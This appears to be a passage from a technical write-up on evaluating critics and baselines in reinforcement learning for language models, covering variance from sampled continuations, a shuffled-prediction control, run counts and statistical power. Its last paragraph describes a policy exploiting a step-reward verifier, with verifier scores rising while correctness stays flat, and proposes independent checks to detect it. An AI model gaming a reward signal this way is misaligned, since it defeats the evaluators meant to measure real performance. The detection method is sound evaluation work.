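The fresh continuations take a lot of compute. Running 256 from each of ten positions in 512 answers would require 1.3 million continuations per batch. But a baseline at λ = 1 can be much less precise. With K continuations, the variance of the advantages at a given state is only 1 + 1/K times what it would be with the exact value, so using nine continuations adds 11% to the variance and using 32 adds 3%. At λ = 0, the advantage is often the difference between two nearby estimates, so the same noise can hide a small change in value.

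Shuffling keeps the spread of the critic's predictions but separates them from the answers they describe, which makes it a harsher comparison than a constant. The critic that predicts success rates of 90% and 10% has an EV of 0.64, which would fall to about −0.64 after shuffling. The critic should keep training on the unshuffled data, so that only the predictions given to the policy change. Pan and colleagues did something similar when they added noise to a trained critic.

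Suppose the policy reaches 40% with shuffled predictions, 46% with the critic and 48% with fresh continuations. The critic then provides three quarters of the gain that fresh continuations do. If using the average for the prompt's other answers also gives 46%, the critic's predictions for individual answers have added nothing measurable. If shuffled predictions and fresh continuations give nearly the same result, we can't use the task to distinguish good critics from bad ones.

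The number of runs limits how small a difference the test can detect. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per critic give a standard error of 1.6 points for the difference between two critics. Ten runs per critic reduce it to 0.9 points. Repeating the test at λ = 1 and at the lower λ used in practice would show whether the critic mainly reduces noise or also assigns credit well.

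A verifier used as a reward needs a similar test, in which the training runs differ only in the source of the step rewards. The final policy should be judged by whether its final answers are correct and by people checking its steps, not by the verifier that trained it. If the verifier's scores keep rising while these independent measures stay flat or fall, the policy is exploiting the verifier.
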